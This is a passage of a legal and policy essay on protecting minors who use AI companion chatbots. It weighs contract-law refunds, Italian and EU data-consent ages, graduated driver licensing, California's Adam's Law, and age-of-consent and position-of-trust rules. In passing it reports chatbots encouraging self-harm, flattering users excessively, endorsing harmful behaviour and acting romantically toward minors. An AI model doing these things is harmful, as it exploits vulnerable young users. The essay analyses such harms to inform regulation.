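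Attachment weakens the remedy further. As Preston notes, a minor who cancels can no longer use the service. Someone who regrets a phone contract is glad to be rid of it, but a teenager attached to a companion has to end the relationship to get her $160 back. Those who most need to leave are probably the least likely to cancel. The reasons for letting minors undo a bargain, poor judgement and unequal power, apply well enough to a companion subscription, but the remedy works much less well because it comes after the months in which the harm occurs.

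### In-app purchases, terms of service and arbitration

The old rule fits in-app purchases better. Chang and Alemi collect news reports from 2010 and 2011 of a 12-year-old who spent about $1,450 on virtual coins for the game FarmVille, an 8-year-old who spent over $1,400 on "Smurfberries", and an 11-year-old who spent about $1,600 on Xbox Live. They argue that such children knew what they were doing and that the right to cancel is too broad online. The 11-year-old certainly knew he was buying something, but he explained that he was getting jealous of things other people had. Spending for that reason is a lapse of self-control under social pressure, and judgement of this kind matures late. The same could happen with an AI companion that sells extra messages or virtual gifts.

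In *I.B. v. Facebook* (2012), minors had used their parents' cards to buy Facebook Credits, a virtual currency. A federal court in California let them pursue their claim that they could cancel the purchases and recover the money.

Minors have found it harder to cancel terms of service. In *A.V. v. iParadigms*, which Preston analyses at length, four high-school students sued the company behind Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that their schools required them to use. The students had clicked "I Agree" to terms that included a broad waiver of liability, and Turnitin kept copies of their essays. In 2008, a federal court in Virginia refused to let them cancel the terms because they had kept two benefits of the contract: their grades and their standing to sue. The appeals court decided the case on copyright grounds and left the contract question open.

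Preston's criticism of the first ruling is persuasive. The grades came from teachers, not from Turnitin, and the students could have sued for copyright infringement without any contract. The traditional rule also requires a minor to return only what she still has. If past use alone prevented cancellation, minors could almost never cancel an online service, since they usually discover the problem by using it.

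Two later federal appeals decisions also limited the right in practice. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2015), the court held that minors who kept using Facebook after suing the company had shown they did not intend to cancel its terms. *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022) concerned a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11, below its minimum age of 13. The court ruled that an arbitrator, not a judge, must decide whether her age let her escape the contract, including its arbitration clause. It reasoned that a voidable contract exists until the minor cancels it.

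These rulings matter for AI because the contract terms may affect far more money than the subscription price. If a chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to hurt herself, her claim for damages would far exceed the $160 in subscription fees, and a liability cap or an arbitration clause could determine how much she can recover. Her right to cancel the contract gives her an argument against both clauses. She could lose that right if she keeps using the service after deciding to sue, and even if she stops, she may have to make the argument to an arbitrator first.

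### Consent to data processing, and Italy's age of 14

Contract law cannot retrieve what she told the chatbot, but data protection law may help. Consent to data processing gives the company permission to use information about her, rather than committing her to a bargain as a contract does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, she can withdraw that permission at any time. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but she can also demand that the company delete data it collected from her as a child, subject to some exceptions. Deletion comes closer than a refund to returning what she disclosed, though it does not undo any habit or attachment she has formed.

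The age for consenting to data processing is lower than the age for contracts. In the United States, COPPA sets it at 13 for services that are directed at children or whose operators know that the user is a child. Article 8 of the GDPR sets a default age of 16 and lets each country lower it as far as 13. This rule applies when a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent as its legal ground for processing. Article 8 also leaves national contract law unchanged. A teenager can therefore be old enough to let a company process her conversations but too young to be bound by its subscription.

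A company may also try to use the contract as its legal ground for processing personal data, since the GDPR permits processing that is necessary to perform a contract. Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante Privacy, ruled this out for minors' data when it opened its inquiry into Replika, a companion chatbot. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the regulator fined Replika's developer 5 million euros after finding that the company had no legal basis for processing users' data and no age-verification system. The developer has challenged the decision in court, according to the regulator's press release, *AI*.

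Italy then set a statutory age limit for AI. Article 4(4) of Law 132/2025 requires a parent or guardian's consent before a child under 14 can access AI technologies, and for the resulting data processing. The official text, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), lets people aged 14 to 17 consent on their own to data processing connected with AI if the information they receive is easy to find and understand. The law does not give them the power to make binding contracts. The age of majority remains 18, as Bird & Bird's *Italy* confirms, and under the Italian Civil Code a minor's contract stays voidable even if she said she was an adult, unless she used deception to hide her age.

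Article 4(4) of the law does not specify who must obtain or check the parent's consent, and it sets no penalty. Under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with a new duty on chatbot companies. One way to resolve this is to treat the companies' duties as coming from data protection law. The drafting history gives this reading some support, since an earlier version published by the Senato della Repubblica required parental consent only for access, and the final text added data processing and a reference to the GDPR.

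Later decrees do not seem to set a procedure for parental consent. Fragala's *Italy's AI framework* describes a decree of September 2026 on police use of AI, criminal penalties, corporate liability and civil litigation. A second decree, in force since 23 October 2026, sets up supervisory authorities, inspections and penalties, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. Neither description mentions such a procedure. A separate bill, which appears in the European Commission's *Draft law on the protection of minors in the digital dimension* (2025), would raise Italy's general age for data consent from 14 to 15. Unless Parliament also amended Law 132, Italy could then have one age for AI and another for other online services.

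The Character.AI case shows how weak a stated age limit can be. *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele* (Mancino, 2026) reports that the company set a minimum age of 16 for European users, yet a tester who declared an age of 15 could still register in April 2025. The regulator fined the company 158,000 euros in July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* adds that the company was late in assessing the risks of its data processing. The GDPR provisions listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* cover matters such as transparency, data protection by default and risk assessment, but do not include Article 8. The test also predates Law 132, so the case offers little evidence of how the new consent rule will work.

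A minimum age for data consent may not address the main danger of AI companions, because a 14-year-old who understands the privacy notice can still become dependent on the chatbot. Montinaro (2025), in *L'accesso dei minori di età ai sistemi di Intelligenza artificiale*, also asks whether consumer law protects minors from manipulation and emotional dependence.

### Whether the risk of refunds deters companies

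Defenders of the infancy doctrine value it as a deterrent. Preston and Crowther describe its purpose as discouraging adults from imposing financial commitments on children and teenagers. A company that might have to refund every payment has a reason to check ages, involve parents or refuse minors altogether. No regulator has to act, and the minor does not have to prove that she was immature or that the company behaved badly.

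The threat of cancellation seems to have been a weak deterrent online. Preston, who supports the doctrine, acknowledged that the prospect of profit had so far outweighed companies' fear of cancellations, though she expected that to change once minors and parents learned their rights. A company loses little when few minors cancel. If 1,000 minors each pay $160 and 20 of them ask for it back, the company refunds $3,200 and keeps $156,800. A class action could change that by combining many small claims, if the terms of service allow one.

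Free services weaken the deterrent further. A teenager who uses a free chatbot has no payment to recover, even if the company earns money from advertising or from her data. Preston answers that the company still loses the protection of its terms when a minor cancels, such as a liability waiver or a licence to use what the teenager wrote. That loss matters when somebody sues for serious harm, but it gives the company little reason to worry about the much larger number of minors who never sue.

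A regulator can fine a service whether or not it charges for access. The Replika fine was about $5.64 million, enough to refund about 35,000 subscribers who had each paid $160. The Character.AI fine was far smaller, so the deterrent effect depends on the size of the fine. Even so, fines suit free chatbots better than refunds do, and a regulator can act without any teenager first having to give up the service.

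### Whether adults understand contracts any better

In *Pervasive Infancy*, Lewis (2020) disputes the assumption that adults can look after themselves, arguing that American adults are no better placed than children to understand most consumer contracts. He cites a study of 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 software companies' websites. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Reading more would not have helped them much, because companies offer these terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Lewis concludes that adults should have the same protections as minors wherever the evidence shows they are in the same position.

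His evidence is strongest on fine print. An adult who never opens a companion chatbot's terms knows no more about its arbitration clause than a 15-year-old does, and neither can negotiate a better one. If ignorance is the reason for releasing the teenager from that clause, it is also a reason to release the adult. A rule against such clauses in all companion contracts would protect both without age checks.

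An adult who ignores the licence may still be better than a minor at judging whether an AI companion is worth $20 a month, or at stopping when it is not. The study of software shoppers did not compare adults with minors on either point. Both may find the fine print equally opaque, but most research on psychosocial maturity suggests that adults are less impulsive.

Giving adults the minor's full right to cancel would also be expensive. Any customer could use a service for eight months and then demand a full refund, and companies would raise prices or stop selling subscriptions. Existing law gives adults narrower ways to undo a contract. A person of any age can challenge a contract that resulted from undue influence, meaning pressure from a trusted or dominant party, but has to prove it. European consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason,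 though they may owe something for a service they have begun to use. That period is probably too short for a customer to notice a growing dependence on an AI companion.

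## Graduated driver licensing and learning through limited use

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) restricts new drivers while they are most likely to crash and removes the restrictions as they gain experience, whereas contract law mostly helps a minor after something has gone wrong. American 16-year-olds crash about four times as often per kilometre driven as drivers aged 30 to 59. Florida introduced the first GDL law in the United States in 1996, and every state had some form of GDL by January 2012, according to *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents*.

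The licence usually comes in three stages. In the learner stage, a teenager can drive only with a fully licensed driver supervising her. In the intermediate stage she can drive alone, but not late at night and, in many states, not with a car full of friends. A full licence removes both limits.

The supervisor makes up for the learner's inexperience by spotting hazards she misses, such as a cyclist. When she first drives without a supervisor, the night and passenger limits keep her from driving after dark or with friends who might distract her. In most states the stages apply only to new drivers under 18, so a 19-year-old who has never driven can skip them, although he is just as inexperienced.

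Unusually direct evidence supports the passenger limit. *Carrying Passengers as a Risk Factor for Crashes Fatal to 16- and 17-Year-Old Drivers* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2000) combined national crash records with a survey of how often people drove and with whom to calculate death rates per trip. A 16-year-old driver was 1.39 times as likely to die on a trip with one passenger as on a trip alone, 1.86 times as likely with two passengers, and 2.82 times as likely with three or more. For 17-year-olds, the figures were 1.48, 2.58 and 3.07. Passengers may not cause the whole difference, since trips with friends may be longer than trips alone. But the risk rose with passengers both by day and by night, and for both sexes.

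The legal scholar Franklin Zimring used the learner's permit as a metaphor for adolescence. In *The Changing Legal World of Adolescence* (1982), he argued that people learn to make free choices by making them, including some bad ones, so the law should give teenagers room to practise while keeping their mistakes from ruining their adult lives. This argument favours limited use over a ban only where practice teaches something and the limits prevent the worst outcomes.

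### Fewer fatal crashes at 16, more at 18

There is good evidence that GDL prevents crashes among the youngest drivers. A 2011 Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling covered 34 studies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* summarises the review as finding that teenage drivers' crash rates fell for every type of crash. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the overall crash rate was about 15% in the first year. The studies compared places or periods with different laws, and none was a randomised trial.

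The estimated benefit varies with the comparison. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* used drivers aged 30 to 59 to account for changes that affected all drivers. States whose laws the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated "good" had 30% lower fatal crash rates at ages 15 to 17 than states with "poor" laws. NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) reports a smaller reduction, of 8% to 14% in fatal crashes at ages 16 and 17, with the largest drops in states that also had other restrictions on young drivers, such as limits on night driving or teenage passengers.

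*Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16-19 year old drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) also covered older teenagers, using quarterly rates of fatal crashes from 1986 to 2007 in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and 12% more among 18-year-olds, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*. MDedge gives the totals since 1996 as 1,348 fewer at 16 and 1,086 more at 18. For every five fatal crashes that GDL seemed to prevent at 16, about four more occurred at 18, an increase that a study stopping at age 17 could not have detected.

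Researchers do not know why fatal crashes rose at 18. One possibility is that some teenagers avoid the rules by waiting until 18 to get a licence, and so go through their riskiest months later and without restrictions. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* tested this idea with a national survey in 2012. Only 54% of respondents had a licence before they turned 18. Those who had waited mostly said they had no car, could get around without one or could not afford to drive, and few seemed to have waited to avoid the rules.

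Another possibility is that GDL shelters young drivers too much, so they reach 18 with less practice driving at night or with friends. They may also have relied on a supervisor's judgement for months. The rise could instead have an unrelated cause that affected 18-year-olds in the same states and years, which this kind of comparison can never fully rule out.

The right remedy depends on the explanation. If people are waiting until 18 to avoid the restrictions, states should extend them to new drivers over 18. If the restrictions shelter people too much, extending them could just delay the problem to a later age.

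Newer evidence suggests that skipping the programme raises the risk of crashing. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) studied 136,643 people in Ohio aged 16 to 24. Applicants under 18 had to follow GDL and take driver training, while older ones were exempt. The under-18s did better in the licensing examination. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, the protocol for a 2025 trial, reports that they also had fewer crashes soon after getting their licences than people who started at 18. This fits the waiting explanation, but people who start at 18 may differ in other ways, such as family income. Ohio also combines GDL with training, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

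It is less clear that limited driving makes people better drivers. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence*, a 2023 trial paper, describes GDL as working mainly by delaying licences and giving teenagers fewer opportunities to crash. Even after the learner stage, crash risk peaks in the first two or three months of driving alone and takes a year and a half to two years to fall to adult levels. *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2024) attributes about three-quarters of young novices' crashes to driver errors, particularly in noticing hazards and responding to them. Evidently, drivers still have a good deal to learn after supervised practice.

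### Whether AI use is enough like driving

GDL relies on several convenient facts about driving. Drivers get safer with practice. Lawmakers know which conditions are most dangerous, a supervisor can see mistakes as they happen, and researchers can count the crashes. A car also works much the same way when a driver is 18 as it did when she was 16.

Dangerous conditions are harder to identify for chatbots than for driving. Long sessions, late-night use, emotional topics and memory of earlier conversations could all plausibly raise the risk. But no known study of chatbots is equivalent to Chen and colleagues' study. Such a study would need to measure how often minors come to harm per conversation, and how that rate varies by hour, length or topic. AI companies hold much of the usage data it would require.

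Supervision is also weaker for AI use than for driving. A parent in the passenger seat watches the same road as the driver and can shout "brake", but a parent whose child is talking to a chatbot usually can't see the conversation. Reading the transcript later reveals more, but it reduces the child's privacy and comes too late for that conversation. The supervising driver must also hold a licence, whereas many parents have used chatbots less than their children have. The company could intervene in time, but it may profit if the conversation continues. The closest match to a driving supervisor is probably a teacher leading a class through an exercise with an AI tutor.

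There is also no obvious outcome to count. Police record serious crashes, but there is no such record when a teenager gradually stops seeing her friends. Some of the worst cases can be counted. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must submit annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Those data will miss most cases of dependence and lost sleep.

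AI products also change much faster than cars. A 13-year-old who learned in 2023 to check whether ChatGPT had invented a reference was learning to handle a particular weakness of chatbots at the time. That practice taught her little about supervising an AI agent that works for hours on its own. Broader habits, such as checking a surprising claim against another source, should stay useful for longer.

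Age tiers often also change how a chatbot behaves, whereas a restricted driver uses an ordinary car on ordinary roads. A teenager whose chatbot never flirts with her gets no practice in handling one that does. That restriction may well be justified, but it limits how much the teen version can prepare her for the adult one.

### California's Adam's Law

California's new chatbot law resembles the intermediate stage of a driving licence in that it lets teenagers use chatbots without an adult present, within limits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving advice from ChatGPT. The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly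 by 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he objected that the state could not prepare young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". This is close to Zimring's argument. OpenAI supported the 2026 law, while a coalition of trade associations opposed the June draft as too prescriptive. Some child-safety groups wanted it stronger.

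The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps marketed as companions. A company can either establish users' ages, largely through an age signal from the phone's operating system, or apply the protections to everyone. A company that excludes minors avoids most of the other duties.

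The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, sets these defaults for minors:

| Setting | Under 16 | 16 and 17 | Nearest driving rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off | Off, unless the company has effective safeguards | None |
| Push notifications | Off | Off | Passenger limit, loosely |
| Longest continuous session | 1 hour | 1 hour | None |
| Total use per day | 2 hours | 2 hours | Night limit, in that both reduce exposure |
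| Parent's power to switch off access | Required | Not required | A parent's power in many states to withdraw consent to a licence |

The memory rule is the most complicated. It prohibits using earlier conversations in later ones but exempts preferences, such as educational settings, and information needed for the child's safety. Users aged 16 and 17 may also reopen a saved conversation, provided the company does not use saved conversations to build lasting profiles of them. The wording is awkward but seems to allow full memory by default at those ages if the company has controls to stop it from undermining safety measures.

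Only a parent can change the defaults, and the company must let parents adjust all of them. The defaults stay in place if no parent has linked an account, whereas OpenAI's original arrangement left a teenager without a linked parent less restricted. The under-16 rule requires companies to give parents an off switch but does not itself ban use, and the requirement ends at 16.

Other protections do not depend on parents. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a minor, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the minor to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the minor excessively. They must also have a plan for crises, which can include notifying a parent.

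The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the defaults and rules on conduct start on 1 July. The first independent audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The law also deletes California's existing duties towards known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and nothing in the text delays that deletion until July. This may leave the first half of 2027 with neither the old duties nor most of the new ones in force.

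Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

### How well the evidence supports the defaults

GDL does not cap the hours a teenager can drive, and some states require a minimum number of hours of supervised practice. A two-hour daily cap on AI use is therefore a reasonable way to reduce exposure but an odd way to build skill. The cap also does not restrict the condition most like night driving, since a teenager in distress could use both hours between midnight and 2 a.m.

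The one-hour limit on sessions has a somewhat better technical case, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. But the law limits how long a person can chat without a break, not the total length of a conversation. A 16-year-old could reopen the same conversation after her break, and any weakening of the safeguards might persist. No known trial supports one hour over, say, 30 minutes or two hours.

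Turning off notifications is the easiest default to defend, even though direct evidence of a benefit is thin. A teenager loses very little, because she can still open the app whenever she likes. Like the passenger limit, this default removes a social prompt when she may find it hard to resist. It also goes further than California's 2024 social media law. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 27002* (2024), that law bars notifications to known minors between midnight and 6 a.m. and during school hours unless a parent consents.

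Memory has no real counterpart in driving, because an ordinary car does not accumulate information about its driver. The worry is that memory helps a chatbot sustain a relationship or return to a harmful subject the next day. A user who has to re-explain her family situation each time may form a weaker attachment, or may only get annoyed. No known study compares minors who use the same companion with and without memory. This default is therefore a precaution, and a company could test it fairly cheaply.

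Some of the better evidence supports the rules on conduct. The Assembly committee cites a Stanford study in which AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single flattering conversation also left participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. If one conversation can do that, a one-hour limit offers little protection, and a rule against excessive flattery addresses the harm more directly.

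The parental override also has a parallel in driving. *Is a driver's license age waiver worth a teen's life?* (Porter, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examines Arkansas's practice of letting parents request a waiver so that a child can drive alone before 16. The case for letting parents decide is stronger for companion chatbots, because their risks fall mainly on the child who uses them, while a driving waiver also endangers other road users.

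Unlike GDL, Adam's Law does not give minors more freedom as they gain experience. A 17-year-old who has used chatbots for four years gets the same defaults as one who is new to them. When they turn 18, both may get full memory, unlimited sessions and romantic role-play all at once. If sheltering explains part of the rise in fatal crashes at 18, this abrupt change is a reason for concern. If waiting explains the rise, the closer parallel is a teenager who loses the protections by claiming to be an adult or moving to an unrestricted service.

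### Whether using AI teaches people to use it safely

Practice can strengthen a bad habit when learners get no sign that something is wrong. A driver who brakes too late usually notices, but someone who accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out, and someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort may feel better each time.

Three randomised trials from 2026 tested how access to an AI tutor affects students. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of typical progress in Sierra Leone, and would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy, an online learning service,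 in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khan Academy produced small gains that were similar with and without its AI tutor, which students seldom used.

The third trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu et al., 2026), involved 30 instructors at a US university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile. Most undergraduates are legally adults, so reaching 18 evidently does not ensure that a student will benefit from an AI tutor.

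The trials differed in country, age, subject and product, so they can't isolate the effect of supervision by the teachers in Sierra Leone, whose role was closest to that of a driving supervisor. The high-school trial that Hallitschke and colleagues described is more useful here. The ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores and the version that gave hints did not, so the difference came from the tool's design and didn't require anyone to learn better habits first.

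All of these trials measured school results, not skill with AI. A student can learn algebra from an AI tutor without getting better at spotting its mistakes, and she can get a poor grade while learning a useful lesson about relying on it. A direct test would give some students a term of guided use and then compare them with others on new tasks, such as finding a false claim in a confident answer or stopping when a chatbot urges them to keep talking. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim that limited use teaches safe use is an extrapolation from driving, where the evidence for learning under restrictions is mixed.

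### Proposals for a digital learner's permit

Birt, an Australian academic, proposes in *Kids need a social media learner's permit* that young people complete a digital-literacy module before they get access to major social and digital platforms. Its questions would include which of several images is AI-generated and why an algorithm might promote certain content. Birt expects critics to object that children will cheat or rush through it, but he answers that even learning how to pass would make them pause and realise that people lie online.

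That is a fair defence of a cheap lesson, but the module is more like the written test for a learner's permit than the months of supervised driving that follow. It mostly tests calm reasoning, so the Reddit poster who had repeatedly sought comfort from chatbots, and who called it "just artificial connection", would presumably have passed. Such a module seems more useful against fake images and false claims than against dependence.

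In KQED's *Should Joining Social Media Be Treated Like Getting A Driver’s License?*, the psychologist Jean Twenge recommends waiting until 16 for a smartphone and until 16 or later for social media. She compares this to driving, where some children might be ready at 12 and others much later, but society settles on one age. A clear number, she says, also makes the decision easier for parents. This is a good argument for a fixed limit, but Twenge borrows only the minimum age from driving law and leaves out the practice. A child who waits until 16 matures but gains no experience with social media.

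A closer copy of GDL would start with guided use in a classroom or with a parent. Solo use would come next, with memory and long sessions still off, and the limits would loosen after some months without serious problems. If inexperience were the only reason for the scheme, it would have to apply to adult beginners too. Someone would also have to define a serious problem, and a company that tracked such problems would be monitoring teenagers' private conversations to grade them. The scheme would be far too elaborate for most uses, such as asking about fermentation, but it is easier to justify for AI companions, where the stakes are higher and a delay matters less.

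States could at least learn from their own rules, as they did with driving. Masten and colleagues could detect the rise at 18 because every state counted fatal crashes the same way for two decades. Adam's Law would suit a similar comparison because it starts on a known date in one state, but its audit reports will be confidential and the public will get only high-level summaries. The June draft would have let qualified researchers use anonymised audit data, but the final law omits that provision.

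## Age-of-consent and close-in-age rules, and relationships with unequal power

The age of consent is the age at which a person's agreement to sexual activity takes legal effect. Below it, an older partner generally commits an offence even if the younger person was willing. The limits on a new driver depend on the driver and the road, but age-of-consent law depends as much on the other person as on the minor. A 15-year-old's consent may therefore be legally valid with a classmate but not with her coach.

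### Canada's age limits and their exceptions

The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* sets the general age at 16 and makes exceptions for partners who are close in age:

| Age of the younger person | Partners with whom consent can count |
|---|---|
| Under 12 | None |
| 12 or 13 | Anyone less than two years older |
| 14 or 15 | Anyone less than five years older |
| 16 or 17 | Anyone of any age |

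None of these permissions applies if the partner is in a position of trust or authority over the young person, if the young person depends on the partner, or if the relationship is exploitative. These exclusions last until the young person turns 18.

Suppose a 15-year-old is dating a 17-year-old from her swimming club. The law permits the relationship because the age gap is less than five years. If he is also her coach, he is probably in a position of authority, and he could then be prosecuted even though she consented.

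Department of Justice Canada's *Age of Consent to Sexual Activity* lists four factors that can indicate exploitation: the young person's age, the age difference, how the relationship developed (for example "quickly, secretly, or over the internet"), and whether the partner may have controlled or influenced the young person. Most of these factors concern the relationship rather than how well the young person understands sex. An accused person who claims a mistake about someone's age must have taken all reasonable steps to find it out.

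In 2008, Canada's Parliament raised the general age of consent to 16 from 14, where it had been since 1890. According to *Bill C-22* (MacKay, 2007), a summary written for members of Parliament, a former justice minister said the bill was aimed at adults who prey on young people, not at consenting teenagers. The five-year close-in-age limit was meant to separate the two groups. Some supporters thought three years would have been enough. Opponents worried that teenagers who believed they were breaking the law would stop asking for advice about contraception or pregnancy.

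### *State v. Limon* and the Kansas exception

Kansas's more cautious "Romeo and Juliet" law kept sex between teenagers a crime when one of them was 14 or 15, but made the penalty much lighter. According to the Kansas Supreme Court's *State v. Limon* (2005), the lighter penalty applied at the time only if the older teenager was under 19 and less than four years older, nobody else was involved, and the two were of opposite sexes.

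Matthew Limon met every condition of the Romeo and Juliet law except the last. In February 2000, a week after his 18th birthday, he had sexual contact with a boy a month short of 15. Both lived at a school for young people with developmental disabilities, and the state accepted that the younger boy had taken part willingly. The trial court sentenced Limon to 206 months in prison, just over 17 years, partly because of two earlier juvenile adjudications for sexual offences. The standard sentence under the Romeo and Juliet law would have been 13 to 15 months.

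The Kansas Supreme Court removed the opposite-sex condition from the law because it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The judges agreed that a state may protect minors from coercion, but they found no factual basis for thinking that same-sex teenage couples were more coercive than others. Asking whether a restriction serves its stated purpose is also useful for AI, where people can easily justify a rule with a respectable reason that does not fit the case.

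### Incapacity, exploitation and leniency towards peers

Lawmakers and judges rely on three different rationales for these rules, and often run them together.

Inability to consent is a fact about the minor, and combines poor judgement with inexperience.

An older or more powerful partner can exploit a young person by using money, status or emotional influence to get them to accept something they would not otherwise have agreed to.

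Relationships between teenage peers are common, and one reason not to punish them is that prosecution can do the teenagers more harm than the relationship did. The Kansas Sentencing Commission, which drafted the state's Romeo and Juliet provision, cited judges' concerns about cases in which the relationship was mutual but parents or others had pushed for charges.

The close-in-age exception mainly serves this last purpose. It also fits the concern about exploitation, since people of similar age usually have similar power. The Kansas Supreme Court explained the exception partly by saying that legislators had decided a relationship between teenagers was less likely to be coercive than one between a child and an older adult.

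The close-in-age exception does not make a minor more able to consent, since a 14-year-old does not understand pregnancy any better when her partner is 15. Kansas treated her participation as voluntary but not legally consensual, so she still lacked capacity and her partner was only less to blame. Canada treats her consent as valid, which implies that she is capable of consenting to some partners. The Canadian rule makes sense only if a large part of the law's purpose is to protect minors from a partner's power over them.

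Age is also a rough measure of power. Kansas prosecutors opposed the exception because, they said, some relationships are predatory even when the two people are close in age. Canada addresses that objection fairly well by excluding relationships of trust, dependency or exploitation from its exception, even when the accused is only 12 or 13.

### Whether a chatbot can be a peer

These laws apply to people, so a court could not convict a chatbot under any of them. A company would have to rely on several premises, most of them false, to argue that a chatbot playing a teenage character can chat romantically with a teenager harmlessly for the same reason that two classmates can date harmlessly.

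A close-in-age rule requires the chatbot to have an age close to the user's, but a chatbot has no age in the relevant sense. Counting from its release date would make most chatbots only a few years old, and the age in a character's profile is text that its creator can change in seconds. Real couples also age together. If a 15-year-old spends five years with a character listed as 15, she will be 20 and the character will still be 15, unless someone edits the profile.

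Close-in-age rules also depend on people of similar age having similar power. Two classmates know about the same amount about relationships, and each can ask around to find out what the other is like. A companion chatbot may draw on everything a 15-year-old has told it over months, while the 15-year-old can learn almost nothing about how the company tuned it. The company can also compare thousands of conversations to see which replies bring people back, whereas the 15-year-old has only personal experience and perhaps unreliable advice from friends.

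Close-in-age rules also rest on the premise that both partners are still growing up. Either teenager can be hurt, so both have a reason to be careful. A chatbot is not growing up, and it offers little of the friction that Neugnot-Cerioli thinks teenagers learn from.

The close-in-age exception also exists to spare young people from punishment. Without it, Limon faced 17 years in prison. A rule against romantic chatbots for minors would penalise a company, and the teenager would at worst lose access, so the main reason for the exception would not apply.

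The premise that the relationship is a normal part of growing up is harder to dismiss. AI use is certainly normal now. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children in the UK use chatbots more than adults do, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. But the peer exception protects a relationship between two young people. If a teenager gains something from a simulated romance, that is an argument about her own interests, and it should be judged without treating the chatbot as her peer.

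### Why the position-of-trust rule fits better

A coach is barred from a relationship with a 16-year-old swimmer because she relies on him, he has influence over her, and he might use it for his own benefit. The company behind a companion chatbot meets the last condition, since it usually earns more when people stay longer or pay for extra features. Whether a teenager relies on the chatbot depends on how she uses it. One who asks for a pasta recipe does not rely on it the way the swimmer relies on her coach, but one who talks to it every night about her parents' divorce may after a few months.

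Authority fits companion chatbots less well, because they have no way to punish a minor for saying no that is comparable to a coach dropping a swimmer from the team or a teacher failing her. The Canadian exclusions for dependency and exploitation are a closer match. Of the four signs of exploitation, the age difference doesn't apply to a chatbot, but the other three can be assessed. A relationship with a companion chatbot forms over the internet, usually in private and sometimes quickly, and how much influence the chatbot has depends on its design.

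The position-of-trust rule is also practical because it preserves the useful part of the relationship, so the coach can still coach. A rule based on the same idea would let a chatbot explain chemistry or listen to a teenager complain about her brother, but forbid it to act as her romantic partner. California's Adam's Law and the teen versions of ChatGPT and Gemini already work roughly like this.

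Treating every chatbot as a coach would take the analogy too far, because a bot that tracks parcels has no special influence over its users. A duty that began only after a user had become dependent would require the company to monitor her emotional state. It is simpler to forbid chatbots from behaving romantically towards any minor on services that can sustain a relationship, even though many users would never have become dependent.

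### A teenage character, an adult mentor and a writing tool

A chatbot might be presented as a 15-year-old called Leo and flirt with a 15-year-old user. Leo has only his age in common with a peer, and that age is fictional, even though this seems the closest case to those a peer exception covers. The profile may make matters worse by suggesting an equality that does not exist. If Leo's conversation became sexually explicit, the company could also face a problem in Canada, where the definition of child pornography covers depictions of people shown as under 18 and some purely written material. That would apply with an adult user too.

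A teenage character does not have to be romantic, though. Leo could play a classmate in a French lesson, and the UK government has acknowledged that human-like characters can help children practise a language under supervision. Neither the peer exception nor the position-of-trust rule is a reason to forbid that.

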